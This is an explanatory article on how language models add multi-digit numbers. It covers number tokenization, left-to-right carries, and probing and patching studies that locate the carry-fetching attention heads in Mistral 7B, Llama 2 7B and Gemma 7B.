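# How language models add numbers that are split across several tokens

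## How numbers are split into tokens, and why carries are hard to write from left to right

A language model is a neural network that continues a text. It reads and writes text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, single characters or groups of digits. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens from a fixed list before the model receives it, and the model can write only tokens from that list. Some tokenizers make every digit a separate token, while others put up to three digits into one token. Adding 147 and 255 is therefore a somewhat different task for a model depending on its tokenizer.

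Researchers often study addition to learn how language models calculate. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, treat it as a controlled testbed because the right answer is easy to compute and the hard cases, long runs of carries, are easy to construct.

### From text to tokens

Each tokenizer has a fixed list of strings, called its vocabulary, and gives each string an ID number. The model uses the ID to look up a vector, a list of real numbers that it learned during training, as Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) explain in *TokSuite*. The IDs are arbitrary, so nothing in the input shows that the token 147 is made up of the digits 1, 4 and 7, or that 148 is the next number. A model can learn these facts only from the training texts in which the tokens occur.

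Most vocabularies are built with byte-pair encoding, a compression procedure that starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair. Without special rules for numbers, this procedure splits them inconsistently. *Right to Left Integer Tokenization* (2024) describes older models in which small numbers, the years from about 1930 to 2020 and round values such as 10000 each had a token, while other numbers were split into irregular pieces. Such a model has to learn the same arithmetic separately for many different pieces. From GPT-3.5 onward, most developers have split numbers into single digits or groups of up to three digits.

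They get this regularity from a rule that splits the text before any merging starts, either isolating every digit or cutting runs of digits into groups of three. If a group such as "123" is not in the vocabulary, the tokenizer has to split it again, as Altıntaş and colleagues point out. This does not happen in Llama 3, whose tokenizer has a single token for every integer from 0 to 999, according to *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

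To write an answer, a model runs once through all its layers (a forward pass) and produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One token is the outcome, usually the most probable. The model appends it to the text and runs again. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, use the sum 147 + 255 = 402 to show what the two kinds of tokenizer make of this:

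| Tokenizer | What the model reads | What the model writes | Output steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-digit | 1, 4, 7, +, 2, 5, 5, = | 4, then 0, then 2 | 3 |
| Three-digit | 147, +, 255, = | 402 | 1 |

To write 402, a model with a single-digit tokenizer outputs only the 4 in the first forward pass and can work out the 0 and the 2 in later passes, when the 4 is already part of the text. A model with a three-digit tokenizer must work out all three digits in one forward pass.

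Tokenization also changes the training signal. During training, the less probability the model gives to the correct next token, the more it is penalised. Suppose the correct answer is 402 and the model favours 403. If each digit is a token, only the last step is penalised. If 402 is a single token, 403 is simply a wrong token, and the model gets no credit for the two correct digits. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026), a later paper by the same three authors, centres on this difference. A random guess has the same chance of getting the whole answer right in both cases: one in ten at each of three steps, or one in a thousand at a single step. But the difficulty is spread differently over the steps, and the paper argues that this turns the same sum into two different learning problems.

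### Which models use which tokenizer

Papers on arithmetic often don't mention the tokenizer. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel and colleagues reviewed 120 papers on mathematical or numerical reasoning from the main computational-linguistics conferences of 2024 and 2025. Eleven mentioned how the models split numbers. Another 83 compared models that use single-digit tokens with models that use multi-digit tokens, without mentioning the difference.

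The brand name is no safe guide either, since Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek have each released models of both kinds.

| Developer | One digit per token | Up to three digits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 2 | Llama 3, 3.1, 3.2 |
| Microsoft | Phi-3 | Phi-4, Phi-4-mini |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, DeepSeek-Math 7B | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Mistral AI | Mistral 7B, and the later Tekken tokenizer | – |
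| Google | Gemma, Gemma 2, Gemma 3 | – |
| Alibaba | Qwen to Qwen2.5, Qwen3 | – |
| Allen Institute for AI | – | OLMo 2, Olmo 3 |
| OpenAI | – | gpt-oss |
| Arcee AI | – | Trinity Large |

Most of these entries rest on the public tokenizer files that Baeumel and colleagues inspected. Several 2026 papers check the newer open models. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports that Qwen3 splits numbers mostly into single digits and Olmo 3 mainly into groups of three. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) ran the numbers 1 to 1,000 through five tokenizers and found single digits in Qwen and groups of up to three in Phi-4 and Phi-4-mini. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open models, like Llama 3, have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. Trinity Large's tokenizer groups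 digits in threes from the right instead of the usual left, so 1234567 becomes 1, 234, 567 (example from *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026).

Developers of closed models publish less, but *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) gave two Claude models increasingly long strings of digits in September 2026 and found that the token count rose at the first digit, the fourth, the seventh and so on up to the fortieth. That pattern fits groups of three from the left, though Anthropic's counting service returns only totals, not token boundaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only model in *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) that uses one token per digit.

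### Column sums and carries

School addition works column by column from the right. Number the columns from 0 (units) upward, and let $t_i$ be the column sum, the sum of the operands' digits in column $i$ before any carry. Let $c_i$ be the carry that arrives in column $i$ from the column on its right. Nothing arrives in the units column, so $c_0 = 0$. The digit of the answer and the next carry are then

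$$s_i = (t_i + c_i) \bmod 10, \qquad c_{i+1} = \left\lfloor \frac{t_i + c_i}{10} \right\rfloor .$$

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. For 147 + 255, the units digits add up to $t_0 = 7 + 5 = 12$, so the units digit of the answer is 2 and the carry is 1. The tens digits add up to $t_1 = 4 + 5 = 9$, and the carry makes 10, so the tens digit is 0 and the carry is again 1. The hundreds digits add up to $t_2 = 1 + 2 = 3$, and the carry makes 4.

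With two operands a column sum lies between 0 and 18 and a carry is either 0 or 1. Only three things can happen:

- If $t_i$ is 10 or more, the column sends a carry, whatever arrives from the right.
- If $t_i$ is 8 or less, the column stops any carry, because even with an extra 1 it reaches only 9.
- If $t_i$ is exactly 9, then $t_i + c_i$ is 9 or 10, and the outgoing carry equals the incoming one. The column passes on whatever arrives.

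Quirke and colleagues label these cases 1, 0 and U, for uncertain, and derive from them an exact method for finding carries from left to right. Whether a column receives a carry depends on the sum of the digits in the column to its right. If that sum is ten or more, a carry arrives, and if it is eight or less, none does. If it is nine, the answer depends on the next column to the right, and so on until a column has a different sum. If every column through the units sums to nine, no carry arrives. A run of nines through which a carry travels is called a carry chain.

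An earlier one-layer model that Quirke and Barez trained made errors because it lacked the uncertain case. Its components recorded only whether a column's own digits make ten or more. For 555 + 446, it answered 0901 instead of 1001. The units produce a carry, and the tens and hundreds each sum to nine, so the carry should pass through both columns. The model added the carry to the tens but didn't carry from there into the hundreds.

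### Why the leading digit comes too early

A person adding on paper starts with the units digit, so they know each carry before they need it. A language model writes 402 from left to right, starting with the 4. With a single-digit tokenizer, the model must therefore determine $c_2$, the carry into the hundreds place, before it writes the tens or units digit.

Changing only the last digit of one operand can change every digit of the answer, as in 147 + 252 = 399 and 147 + 253 = 400. A model that writes the answer from left to right must therefore take account of the units column before it can tell whether the first digit is 3 or 4. The units column can also change the length of the answer, and so its first token, as in 555 + 444 = 999 and 555 + 448 = 1003.

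The prompt contains both operands in full, but the model has no written intermediate result to work from. It has to compute the carry internally, either in the forward pass that produces the leading digit or while processing the operands just before it. Training does not directly push the model to have the later digits ready at that point. According to *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* by Baeumel and colleagues, producing the first digit requires more than the training signal at that position rewards, and a model learns about later columns only to the extent that this helps it produce the current digit.

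How often does it help to look far ahead? Take random digits. There are 100 equally likely pairs in a column, and ten of them sum to nine (0 + 9, 1 + 8 and so on up to 9 + 0). Another 45 sum to ten or more, and 45 to eight or less. So a model that looks only one column ahead finds the carry undecided 10% of the time. Two columns leave it undecided only when both sum to nine, which happens 1% of the time, and each further column divides the remainder by ten again. (In a three-digit sum two columns are all there is, and the units column leaves nothing open.)

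*The Lookahead Limitation* underestimates how often a column sums to nine, and this affects the benchmark it uses to measure real models. It treats the 19 possible column sums, 0 to 18, as equally likely, so nine would occur about 5% of the time. A model that looks one column ahead, and guesses at random whether there is a carry when that column sums to nine, would then get the leading digit right 97.4% of the time. But nine is the most common sum of two random digits. It comes from 10 of the 100 possible digit pairs, while 0 and 18 each come from only one. With these frequencies, the same model would be right 95% of the time.

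Ignoring distant columns causes few errors on ordinary sums, which is presumably part of why models are weak at long carry chains. Quirke and colleagues added extra examples of these chains to the training data, and most of their small models then got fewer than ten problems in a million wrong on sums of five to fifteen digits. So the architecture can handle carries from left to right, at least when trained to do so.

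Carries are still hard with a three-digit tokenizer. In a short sum, the model must work out every carry in one forward pass because it writes all three digits as a single token. In a longer sum, a chunk can also depend on a carry from the chunks to its right, which the model hasn't written yet. Llama 3 reads 231234 + 124514 as 231, 234 and 124, 514, and writes the answer as 355, 748. Fu and colleagues describe each output chunk as the sum of two input chunks plus an incoming carry of 0 or 1, modulo 1000. A chunk sum of 999 passes an incoming carry on to the next chunk, just as a column sum of nine does when digits are added one at a time. This happens in one in a thousand random pairs of chunks, exactly when all three columns sum to nine.

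A model can avoid this difficulty by writing out the columns one by one before it answers, calling a calculator, or writing the digits in reverse. Researchers who study carries generally rule out these methods. Baeumel and colleagues, in *The Lookahead Limitation*, give the model only "147 + 255 = ", sometimes after one solved example, and have it continue immediately. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) is stricter and accepts exactly one token as the answer; on sums between 200 and 999, Llama 3 8B gets about 99% right under this rule. Such experiments test only direct answers, so they are a poor guide to how well an assistant adds when it can write out its working or use a calculator.

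### How researchers look inside a model

Mistral, Llama, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers with the same design. At every token position the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. It starts as the vector the model looks up for that token, and each layer reads it and adds to it. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute the probabilities for the next token. In "147 + 255 =" the final position is the equals sign, so the information needed to predict the first digit of the answer has to reach that position.

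An attention head at one position selects earlier positions and copies part of their vectors to its own. For example, it can fetch the tens digits of both operands, but it cannot read from positions further to the right. MLP layers, which each contain thousands of units called neurons, transform the vector at a single position without access to any other.

In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) found that small two-layer models trained on addition split the task between their layers. The first layer mostly adds the digits within each column. In the second, the attention heads determine which positions need a carried one, and the MLP layer adds it. These models were encoders, which take in the whole input at once, but small models that read from left to right, as language models do, worked in much the same way.

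Researchers find out what a vector contains by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some quantity from the vector. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel and colleagues collected the vectors at the last token of 4,500 addition problems, trained a one-layer probe for each digit of the answer at each layer of the model, and tested the probes on 500 other problems. If a probe succeeds, the vector contains the information in a form that a simple classifier can use.

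A probe can find information that the model does not use. A vector may contain the units digit as a by-product that no later layer uses. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) cites a finding that the vectors are visibly arranged by the size of the number at all layers, but the evidence that this arrangement influences the output is limited to the early ones. A powerful probe may also do the sum itself, since the vectors contain the operands too. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, a probe with an extra hidden layer beat chance on digits that the model did not yet need, at layers where a linear probe did not. Baeumel and colleagues concluded that the stronger probe was partly solving the problem. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the information may be present in a form that the probe cannot read.

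Activation patching is a more direct test of whether the model uses a particular internal value. A researcher runs the model on 147 + 253 and stores a value, such as the output of one attention head, then runs the model on 147 + 252 and substitutes the stored value. If that head supplies the carry into the hundreds, the model should now begin its answer with 4 instead of 3. A good experiment also includes swaps that should not change the answer. When Quirke and colleagues swapped values between problems that differed in the deciding carry, only the affected digit of the answer changed. Swaps between problems with the same carry did not change it.

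Ablation is a cruder method. The researcher switches off a component, by setting its output to zero or to its average over many problems, and sees what the model can no longer do. In the models that Quirke and colleagues examined closely, no single component was necessary for the carry because others could stand in for it, so switching them off one at a time would have missed the mechanism. They therefore also did the reverse, keeping 48 of the 152 components in a five-digit model, counted separately at each token position, and replacing the outputs of the rest with averages. The model retained 94% of its accuracy, but none when the 48 components were chosen at random. When they used a harsher replacement, values taken from other problems, the figure for the chosen 48 fell to 62%, so the size of an ablation effect depends partly on the replacement values.

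## How the pieces of a long number are gathered at its last token

In 231234, the token 231 stands for 231 thousand, but only because three more digits follow. Because attention cannot reach later tokens, the vector at 231 is exactly the same whether the number stops there or goes on. Llama 3 groups digits from the left, which makes the value of a chunk depend on the exact number of digits still to come:

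| Number | Tokens in Llama 3 | What the token 231 is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 231 | 231 | 231 |
| 2312 | 231, 2 | 2,310 |
| 23123 | 231, 23 | 23,100 |
| 231234 | 231, 234 | 231,000 |
| 2312345 | 231, 234, 5 | 2,310,000 |

Models with single-digit tokenizers have the same problem with each digit. The 1 in 147 stands for one hundred only because two digits follow it.

A model could deal with this in two ways. It could keep a running value $v$ and update it whenever a new token arrives. If the token has $k$ digits and the value $p$, the update is

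$$v_{\text{new}} = 10^k\, v_{\text{old}} + p,$$

so 231 followed by 234 gives 231 × 1000 + 234. No step needs to look ahead, and the vector at the last token ends up with the value of the whole number. Or the model could leave the pieces where they are and work out their place values later, at the position where the answer begins, since the whole operand is visible from there.

*IGC* (Dietz and Klakow, 2025) attached a calculator module to an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The module had to extract the operands' digits from the model's vectors. Dietz and Klakow first numbered the digits from the units place, as in school addition, but this caused significant problems because the three-digit chunks make it harder to infer each digit's position. Numbering from the leading digit solved these problems. A likely reason is that the model can determine a digit's distance from the start of the number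 as soon as it reads the digit, but not its distance from the end.

Other proposals change how numbers are written. *NumeroLogic* (2024) puts the digit count in front of each number, so the model can determine the first digit's place value before processing that digit. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) marks each group of three digits with its magnitude, as in 123k for 123 thousand.

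### Reading earlier pieces from the last token

Ordinary models get no such markers. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of a long number is present at its last token. The study took BBC news text newer than the models it examined and replaced the numbers in it with numbers between $10^3$ and $10^{18}$, which take up two to six tokens. It then tested whether probes could identify every piece of a number from the vector at its last token alone. The reported results are for the one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

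The design of the probe matters here. Language models represent numbers largely through sine waves, a pattern that recurs across model families, and the probe has this pattern built in. It first reduces the vector to a list of features $z_1, z_2, \dots$ and gives each feature one sine wave. The score for a candidate number $r$ between 0 and 999 is

$$\text{score}(r) = \sum_j z_j\, a_j \sin(\phi_j + f_j r),$$

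and the candidate with the highest score is the probe's answer. Training sets the amplitude $a_j$, phase $\phi_j$ and frequency $f_j$ of each wave, along with the way the features are computed from the vector.

The probes identified the token just before the last one with 99% accuracy, such as the 231 in 231234. Accuracy fell quickly once numbers had more than three tokens, and it was close to zero for the token five places back. Only six-token (18-digit) numbers have a token that far back, and it is the leading one, which matters most for the number's size. The last token of an 18-digit number therefore doesn't hold a complete copy of the number, or at least not one that these probes can read. The copy is much better for numbers of two or three tokens, which are more typical of addition experiments.

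Štefánik and colleagues compared their probe with TunedLens, a general-purpose tool for reading a model's intermediate vectors. For each layer, TunedLens learns a simple transformation that imitates the effect of the remaining layers, and the model's own output step then turns the result into token probabilities. TunedLens could recover number pieces at most two positions later, with only 50% accuracy, while traces of ordinary words were detectable up to five positions later. The tool was poor at reading numbers, so its results alone would have wrongly suggested that models lose number pieces faster than words.

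The result for words suggests that a trace of 231 at the position of 234 may have nothing to do with arithmetic. If words also leave traces at later positions, the model may just be keeping information about the last few tokens, which helps it predict text in general.

Fu and colleagues probed the last token's vector for remainders instead of pieces. In a middle layer of each of seven models, they tried to read the remainder when numbers up to 999,999 are divided by 2, 5, 7, 10, 100 and 1000. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the probes for Llama 3 8B scored 98.5 for division by 100 and 92.1 for division by 1000. For division by 7, the probes did no better than guessing in any of the seven models.

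Most of this test is easier for the Llama models than Fu and colleagues suggest. They present it as hard because the last token alone does not determine the number, but the remainder of 231234 after division by 1000 is 234, which is the last token. Earlier tokens matter only when the last one has fewer than three digits, as in 23123, where the last token is 23 and the remainder is 123. If the test numbers were drawn evenly from the whole range, about 90% of them had six digits and did not test gathering at all. Division by 10,000 is more informative because the remainder of 231234 then includes the 1 from the first token, and Fu and colleagues report that this remainder can also be read. GPT-2's score of 98.1 for division by 1000 may also be more informative than Llama's, because GPT-2's older tokenizer splits numbers irregularly and the last token can be shorter than three digits.

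The remainder after division by 7 depends on every digit, so reading it at the last token would be evidence that the pieces had been gathered there. For a six-digit number, it can be found by subtracting the first three-digit chunk from the last and taking the remainder of the result. For 231234, 234 − 231 = 3, so the remainder is 3. A probe's failure to read this remainder from longer numbers is only weak evidence that the pieces have not arrived, because the same kind of probe also failed on single-token numbers, which have no pieces to gather, in every model up to eight billion parameters.

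### From separate pieces to one quantity

Even if a probe can read both 231 and 234 from a vector, the vector may not represent 231234 as a single quantity. It could hold the two pieces separately, without the information that the first is multiplied by a thousand.

Separate evidence suggests that models represent a number's overall size. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, studied Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which split numbers into single-digit tokens. They trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of an operand from the vector at its last digit. In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, the probe gave nearly the same estimate for all numbers of the same length, so it was mainly detecting the digit count. By layer 10, its estimates were close to the true values. In another test, with eight-digit numbers, the probes could recover the value of the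 number so far at every digit, for example 12 at the 2 of 12345678 and 123 at the 3. This is expected if the model keeps a running value.

However, the estimates are too rough for addition. At every layer, fewer than half fell within 1% of the true value, and probes with an extra hidden layer did no better. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) reports a similar signal at the last token of numbers in several models with seven or eight billion parameters. In Mistral 7B, the median error was 2.3% on text with a fixed format and 19% on scientific papers. An error of 2.3% on 231234 is about 5,300, so an estimate that rough can't determine the last three digits.

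An exact sum needs a more precise code, and the digits are the obvious candidate. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reports a separate circular code for each digit, with more influence on the output than the magnitude codes described in earlier work. It leaves open whether models also hold other, redundant codes. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) also finds traces of digit structure, but there the logarithm of the number explains 55–63% of the variation in the distances between number vectors, and the digit count only 8–15%. These results are compatible because magnitude can account for most of the overall arrangement of the vectors while the model uses a smaller, more exact part of them for arithmetic.

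### Which copy addition uses

Zhu and colleagues tested this using activation patching in Mistral 7B. They had the model add 5678 and 1234, then 9999 and 1234. They copied vectors from layer 8 of the second run into the first, one digit position at a time.

| Digit of 5678 whose vector was replaced | Model's answer | The sum this matches |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6912 | 5678 + 1234 |
| 5 | 10912 | 9678 + 1234 |
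| 6 | 7212 | 5978 + 1234 |
| 7 | 6932 | 5698 + 1234 |
| 8 | 6913 | 5679 + 1234 |
| all four | 11233 | 9999 + 1234 |

The important patch, at the 8, inserts a vector from which a probe decodes 9999, the value of the whole operand. If the addition used that value, the answer would be 11233, but the answer rises by only 1, as if only the units digit had changed. The value of the whole number is present at the last digit's position, but the addition takes only the units digit from there and gets the other digits from their own positions.

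The results across layers make it less likely, though still possible, that later layers copy the other digits to the last digit's position again after the patch and that the addition uses this later copy. Patches at the digits had a large effect until about layer 14, while from about layer 20 on, the patches that mattered were those at the final position of the prompt. Patches at the words after the first operand had almost no effect, even though a probe could still read the operand there. This fits an account in which the digits move from their own positions to the end of the prompt without first being assembled into a number. However, patches at the last digit had a larger effect in early layers than this account predicts, and this remains unexplained.

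The experiment also shows that the place value of the 5 must come from a later position. The model computes the vector at the 5 before it reads 678, so this vector cannot contain the information that the 5 counts thousands. Yet replacing it with the vector for a 9 raises the answer by exactly 4,000. The patches cannot show which later position supplies the place value, because 9999 has as many digits as 5678, so no patch changed the number's length.

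When comparing numbers rather than adding them, Qwen2.5 7B, another model with single-digit tokens, does use a quantity gathered at the last token. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked it for the larger of two two-digit numbers and found one direction in the vector at a number's last digit that carries the number's magnitude. Replacing only the component along this direction at the first number changed the model's answer in 94% of test cases. An attention head in layer 14 copies the first number's magnitude to the last digit of the second number, where MLP neurons compare the two.

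The model uses the magnitude gathered at the last token only to decide which number is larger, and then writes the answer from the digits. In one prompt containing 55 and 33, Hindupur and colleagues replaced the whole vector at the last digit of 33 with one from a prompt containing 55 and 70. The model then treated the second number as the larger and answered 30, taking the 3 from the unchanged first digit and the 0 from the patched second digit. Not every patched answer was mixed in this way, but the mixed ones show that digits can reach the output separately even when the model has just used the magnitude of the whole number. A rough magnitude is enough for most comparisons, which may be why the gathered copy matters for comparison and not for Mistral's addition.

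Both patching experiments used single-digit tokens, so their results may not hold for three-digit chunks. The nearest parallel is a study of words. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) took words that Llama 2 7B reads as two tokens and patched one component at a time at the second token. The attention output of layer 1 had the largest effect, closing 53% of the gap between the two runs, while patches before that layer had no effect. If the model moves number chunks the same way, 231 reaches the position of 234 in the earliest layers, long before the model starts to add. The word experiment doesn't test whether the model then uses both chunks from that position when it adds.

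Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, come closest to testing whether Llama 3 needs the gathered copy. They showed that Llama 3 8B can still add when its operands exchange no information for about the first half of the layers and then pass information only to the final position. Their operands, 0 to 100, were single tokens, and they left longer numbers to future work. Applied to 231234, the same restriction would keep information about 231 from reaching the position of 234. If the model still added correctly, it would not need the gathered copy. A drop in accuracy would be harder to interpret, because the restriction would also remove any sign at 234's position that 234 is the second chunk of a number rather than a separate number.

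## Attention heads that fetch the carry in Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B

Patching experiments by Zhu and colleagues showed that in Mistral 7B the operands' digits reach the end of the prompt somewhere between layers 14 and 20. To write the first digit of the answer, the model also needs to know whether that digit's column receives a carry. In *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, Peixu, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched for the components that deliver this carry in three models with single-digit tokenizers: Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. In each model, a few attention heads supply most of the carry information when the carry comes from the column immediately to the right, but they contribute much less when it comes from further away.

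### Pairs of sums with and without a carry

The experiment uses pairs of sums in which one column, the deciding column, adds up to ten or more in one sum, producing a carry, but not in the other. Any columns between the deciding column and the digit being written add up to nine, so they pass on a carry if they receive one. Let $d$ be the distance in columns from the digit being written to the deciding column. At $d = 1$ the deciding column is immediately to the right of that digit, and at $d = 4$ there are three columns between them that each add up to nine.

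| $d$ | Sum with a carry | Partner without a carry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 + 28 = 62 | 34 + 21 = 55 |
| 2 | 347 + 258 = 605 | 347 + 251 = 598 |
| 3 | 3472 + 2529 = 6001 | 3472 + 2524 = 5996 |
| 4 | 34721 + 25279 = 60000 | 34721 + 25273 = 59994 |

The two sums in each row differ only in the last digit of the second operand, but one answer begins with 6 and the other with 5.

Peixu and colleagues then patched one attention head at a time, and only one ingredient of it. An attention head gives each position $j$ that it can read a weight $a_j$, and takes from that position a value vector $v_j$, which holds the information it can copy. Its output, before the model maps it back into the residual stream, is the weighted sum

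$$o = \sum_j a_j v_j .$$

If $k$ is the position of the deciding digit, replacing $v_k$ with the vector $v'_k$ from the partner sum changes this output by $a_k (v'_k - v_k)$. The patch changes what the head copies from the deciding digit but not how strongly the head attends to it. A head that gives the deciding digit no weight therefore shows no effect, even if the digit's vector contains everything needed for the carry.

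### Heads that read the next column

The measure is how many percentage points the patch shifts the probability of the answer's digit. In the table, 17:25 means head 25 in layer 17, with layers and heads both numbered from zero.

| Model | Strongest heads, $d = 1$ | Largest effect, $d = 1$ | Strongest heads, $d = 2$ | Largest effect, $d = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 20:30, 17:25 | 52 points | 15:20, 3:17 | 2 points |
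| Llama 2 7B | 15:15, 13:23 | 32 points | 14:4, 14:7 | 4 points |

The sharp drop between $d = 1$ and $d = 2$ makes sense given where these heads attend. As the model writes each digit of the answer, they attend to the two operand digits one column to the right. In 347 + 258, they attend to the 4 and the 5 for the hundreds digit, then to the 7 and the 8 for the tens digit. At $d = 1$, those digits decide the carry. At $d = 2$, they sum to nine, so the carry depends on the digits one column further right, which the heads give little weight.

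Peixu and colleagues conclude that different heads process carries of different lengths. The evidence for longer carries is weak, since patching the best head at $d = 2$ changes the probability by only two to four points. Many heads might each contribute a little, which patching one head at a time would miss, but these results don't show that any head is dedicated to two-column carries.

The heads still matter when the digit they affect is not at the start of the answer. Peixu and colleagues added digits before and after the original ones, chosen to produce no carries of their own. For example, 347 + 258 could become 2134752 + 3225815, where the digit of interest is the third one the model writes. The same two heads ranked first in Mistral and in Llama 2, and the largest effect at $d = 1$ hardly changed (51 to 54 points in Mistral, 31 to 32 in Llama 2).

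The three models fetch the carry at different depths. The influential heads are in layers 15 to 20 of 32 in Mistral and start at layer 13 of 32 in Llama 2. In Gemma 7B they are in layers 20 to 23. Peixu and colleagues give Gemma 26 layers, but Google's report, *Gemma* (2024), lists 28. With 28 layers, Gemma's heads are about three quarters of the way up, compared with about halfway in the other two.

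Peixu and colleagues also mapped the vectors at the equals sign in two dimensions, placing similar vectors close together, and the results fit these locations. In Llama 2, sums with and without a carry were mixed together at layer 12 but separated at layer 13, which contains the earliest strong head. In Mistral, they separated at layer 17, which contains one of the two strongest heads. The digit without its carry took shape gradually over many layers. Such maps can distort distances, so they are weaker evidence than the patches, but they still support the same layers.

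Patching the outputs of the MLP layers, mostly the earlier ones, also changed the answer, but the effect almost disappeared when the two strongest heads kept their original values. The early MLP layers therefore influence the carry mainly by preparing what the heads later copy. They may already compute whether the column's sum reaches ten, or they may only put the digits into a form that later layers can add; the experiment does not show which.

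Each layer of Mistral 7B has 32 heads but only eight sets of value vectors, as *A Implies B* (2024) points out in a study of logical reasoning in the same model. Four heads share each set, such as heads 24 to 27. Changing a shared vector changes the input of all four heads, so a patch can affect head 25 alone only if it acts on that head's own copy of the vector. Gemma 7B doesn't have this problem, because each of its 16 heads per layer has its own value vectors.

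### The same heads in two descendants

Kruthoff had already found these heads in 2024 by another method. He gave 1,000 random four-digit sums to Llemma 7B and Zephyr 7B and looked for heads whose attention moves one digit further with each position, forming a staircase. About 200 heads in each model showed at least part of this pattern. He then switched off, in pairs, the eight that showed it most often.

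In Llemma the important pair was 13:23 and 15:15. In Zephyr there were two important pairs, 17:25 with 17:26 and 20:30 with 20:31. Llemma is a descendant of Llama 2, by way of a version trained on code, according to Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Llemma*. Zephyr is a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, as Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, explain. Kruthoff's search therefore turned up exactly the two strongest heads that Peixu and colleagues found in each parent model. A model with 1,024 heads has more than 500,000 possible pairs, so coincidence is out of the question. The result also means that further training on mathematics or conversation left the heads in place. (Both of Zephyr's pairs consist of heads that share value vectors, so in Mistral it may be safer to speak of two groups than of two heads.)

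Kruthoff called them addition heads because he thought they brought together the digits to be added. Without its pair, Llemma's accuracy fell from 87% to 30%, and without either of its pairs, Zephyr's fell from 85% to about 35%. These figures fit just as well if the heads only fetch the carry. About 17% of random four-digit sums have no carry from one column to the next ($0.55^3$, since a column without an incoming carry sends none 55% of the time), so a model that lost most carries and nothing else would have an accuracy somewhat above 17%.

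### What the models lose without them

We can tell which description is better from the kind of error the models make. Peixu and colleagues set the output of the two strongest heads in each model to zero and tested the models on sums with a carry from the next column.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Changed answers that only lack the carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 99.2% | 34.8% | 97.8% |
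| Llama 2 7B | 91.2% | 17.5% | 98.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 99.3% | 1.5% | 99.4% |

With these heads zeroed out, a model typically begins its answer to 34 + 28 with 5 instead of 6. It still adds the 3 and the 2 correctly but fails to add the carry, so the error is unlikely to come from general damage, which is a risk when zeroing out part of a network. The error also shows that these models write the digit without a carry by default, and that the heads supply the signal to raise it by one. In Gemma, almost nothing else supplies that signal. Mistral still gets about a third of the carries right, perhaps because of neighbouring heads such as 17:26 and 20:31.

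Longer chains are harder to interpret. In 34721 + 25279 and its partner 34721 + 25273, a head that attends to the next column finds a 4 and a 5 both times, so it has no means of telling the sums apart. A model that relied on it could still get every sum with a carry right, simply by always carrying when the next column sums to nine. It would then get every partner wrong. Accuracy on chains of four therefore means little until it stands beside accuracy on the partners. If $p$ is the share of correct answers with a carry and $q$ the share without one, then

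$$p + q - 1$$

is 1 for a model that always knows. It is 0 for a model that always carries, one that never does and one that flips a coin.

The same applies to ablations. If switching off a head lowers $p$ by 30 points and raises $q$ by 30, the model has lost a tendency to carry but is no worse at recognising when a carry is due. When Peixu and colleagues repeated the ablation on sums with a carry at $d = 4$ and $d = 10$, at least 97% of the changed answers again lacked only the carry. So the heads make a carry more likely in some of these sums too. Since the patches at $d = 2$ had so little effect, this is more likely due to a general tendency to carry when the next column sums to nine than to information about the distant digits. Baeumel and colleagues argue for the same one-column limit from models' errors.

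### Telling the heads when to carry

If the heads fail on long chains because they attend to the wrong column, redirecting them should help. Peixu and colleagues redirected them while the model was writing its answer, without retraining it. Before the model writes each digit, a program applies the exact left-to-right carry rule to the operands' digits. If a carry is due, the program finds the column that produces it and sets the carry heads' attention on that column's two digits to the strength associated with a carry. If none is due, it sets the attention to zero, so the model defaults to the digit without a carry.

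| Digits per operand | Mistral 7B alone | Mistral 7B with reweighting | Gemma 7B alone | Gemma 7B with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.2% | 72.5% | 7.7% | 15.5% |
| 20 | 3.0% | 38.2% | 0.1% | 4.3% |
| 30 | 0.05% | 14.1% | 0.01% | 1.1% |
| 40 | 0% | 4.6% | 0% | 0.4% |

The jump at 20 digits, which the paper's abstract rounds to "from 2% to 38%", comes from a program that works out every carry from the true digits before it intervenes on the model. Mistral doesn't have to work out the carries, so the jump doesn't measure what it can do by itself. The same digits would be enough to calculate the sum without the model.

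The result is more useful as a test of the mechanism. Changing the attention of a few heads is enough to make the model carry or not carry. The later layers can therefore use a correct signal about a distant column when they receive one, but the model lacks a way to find that column.

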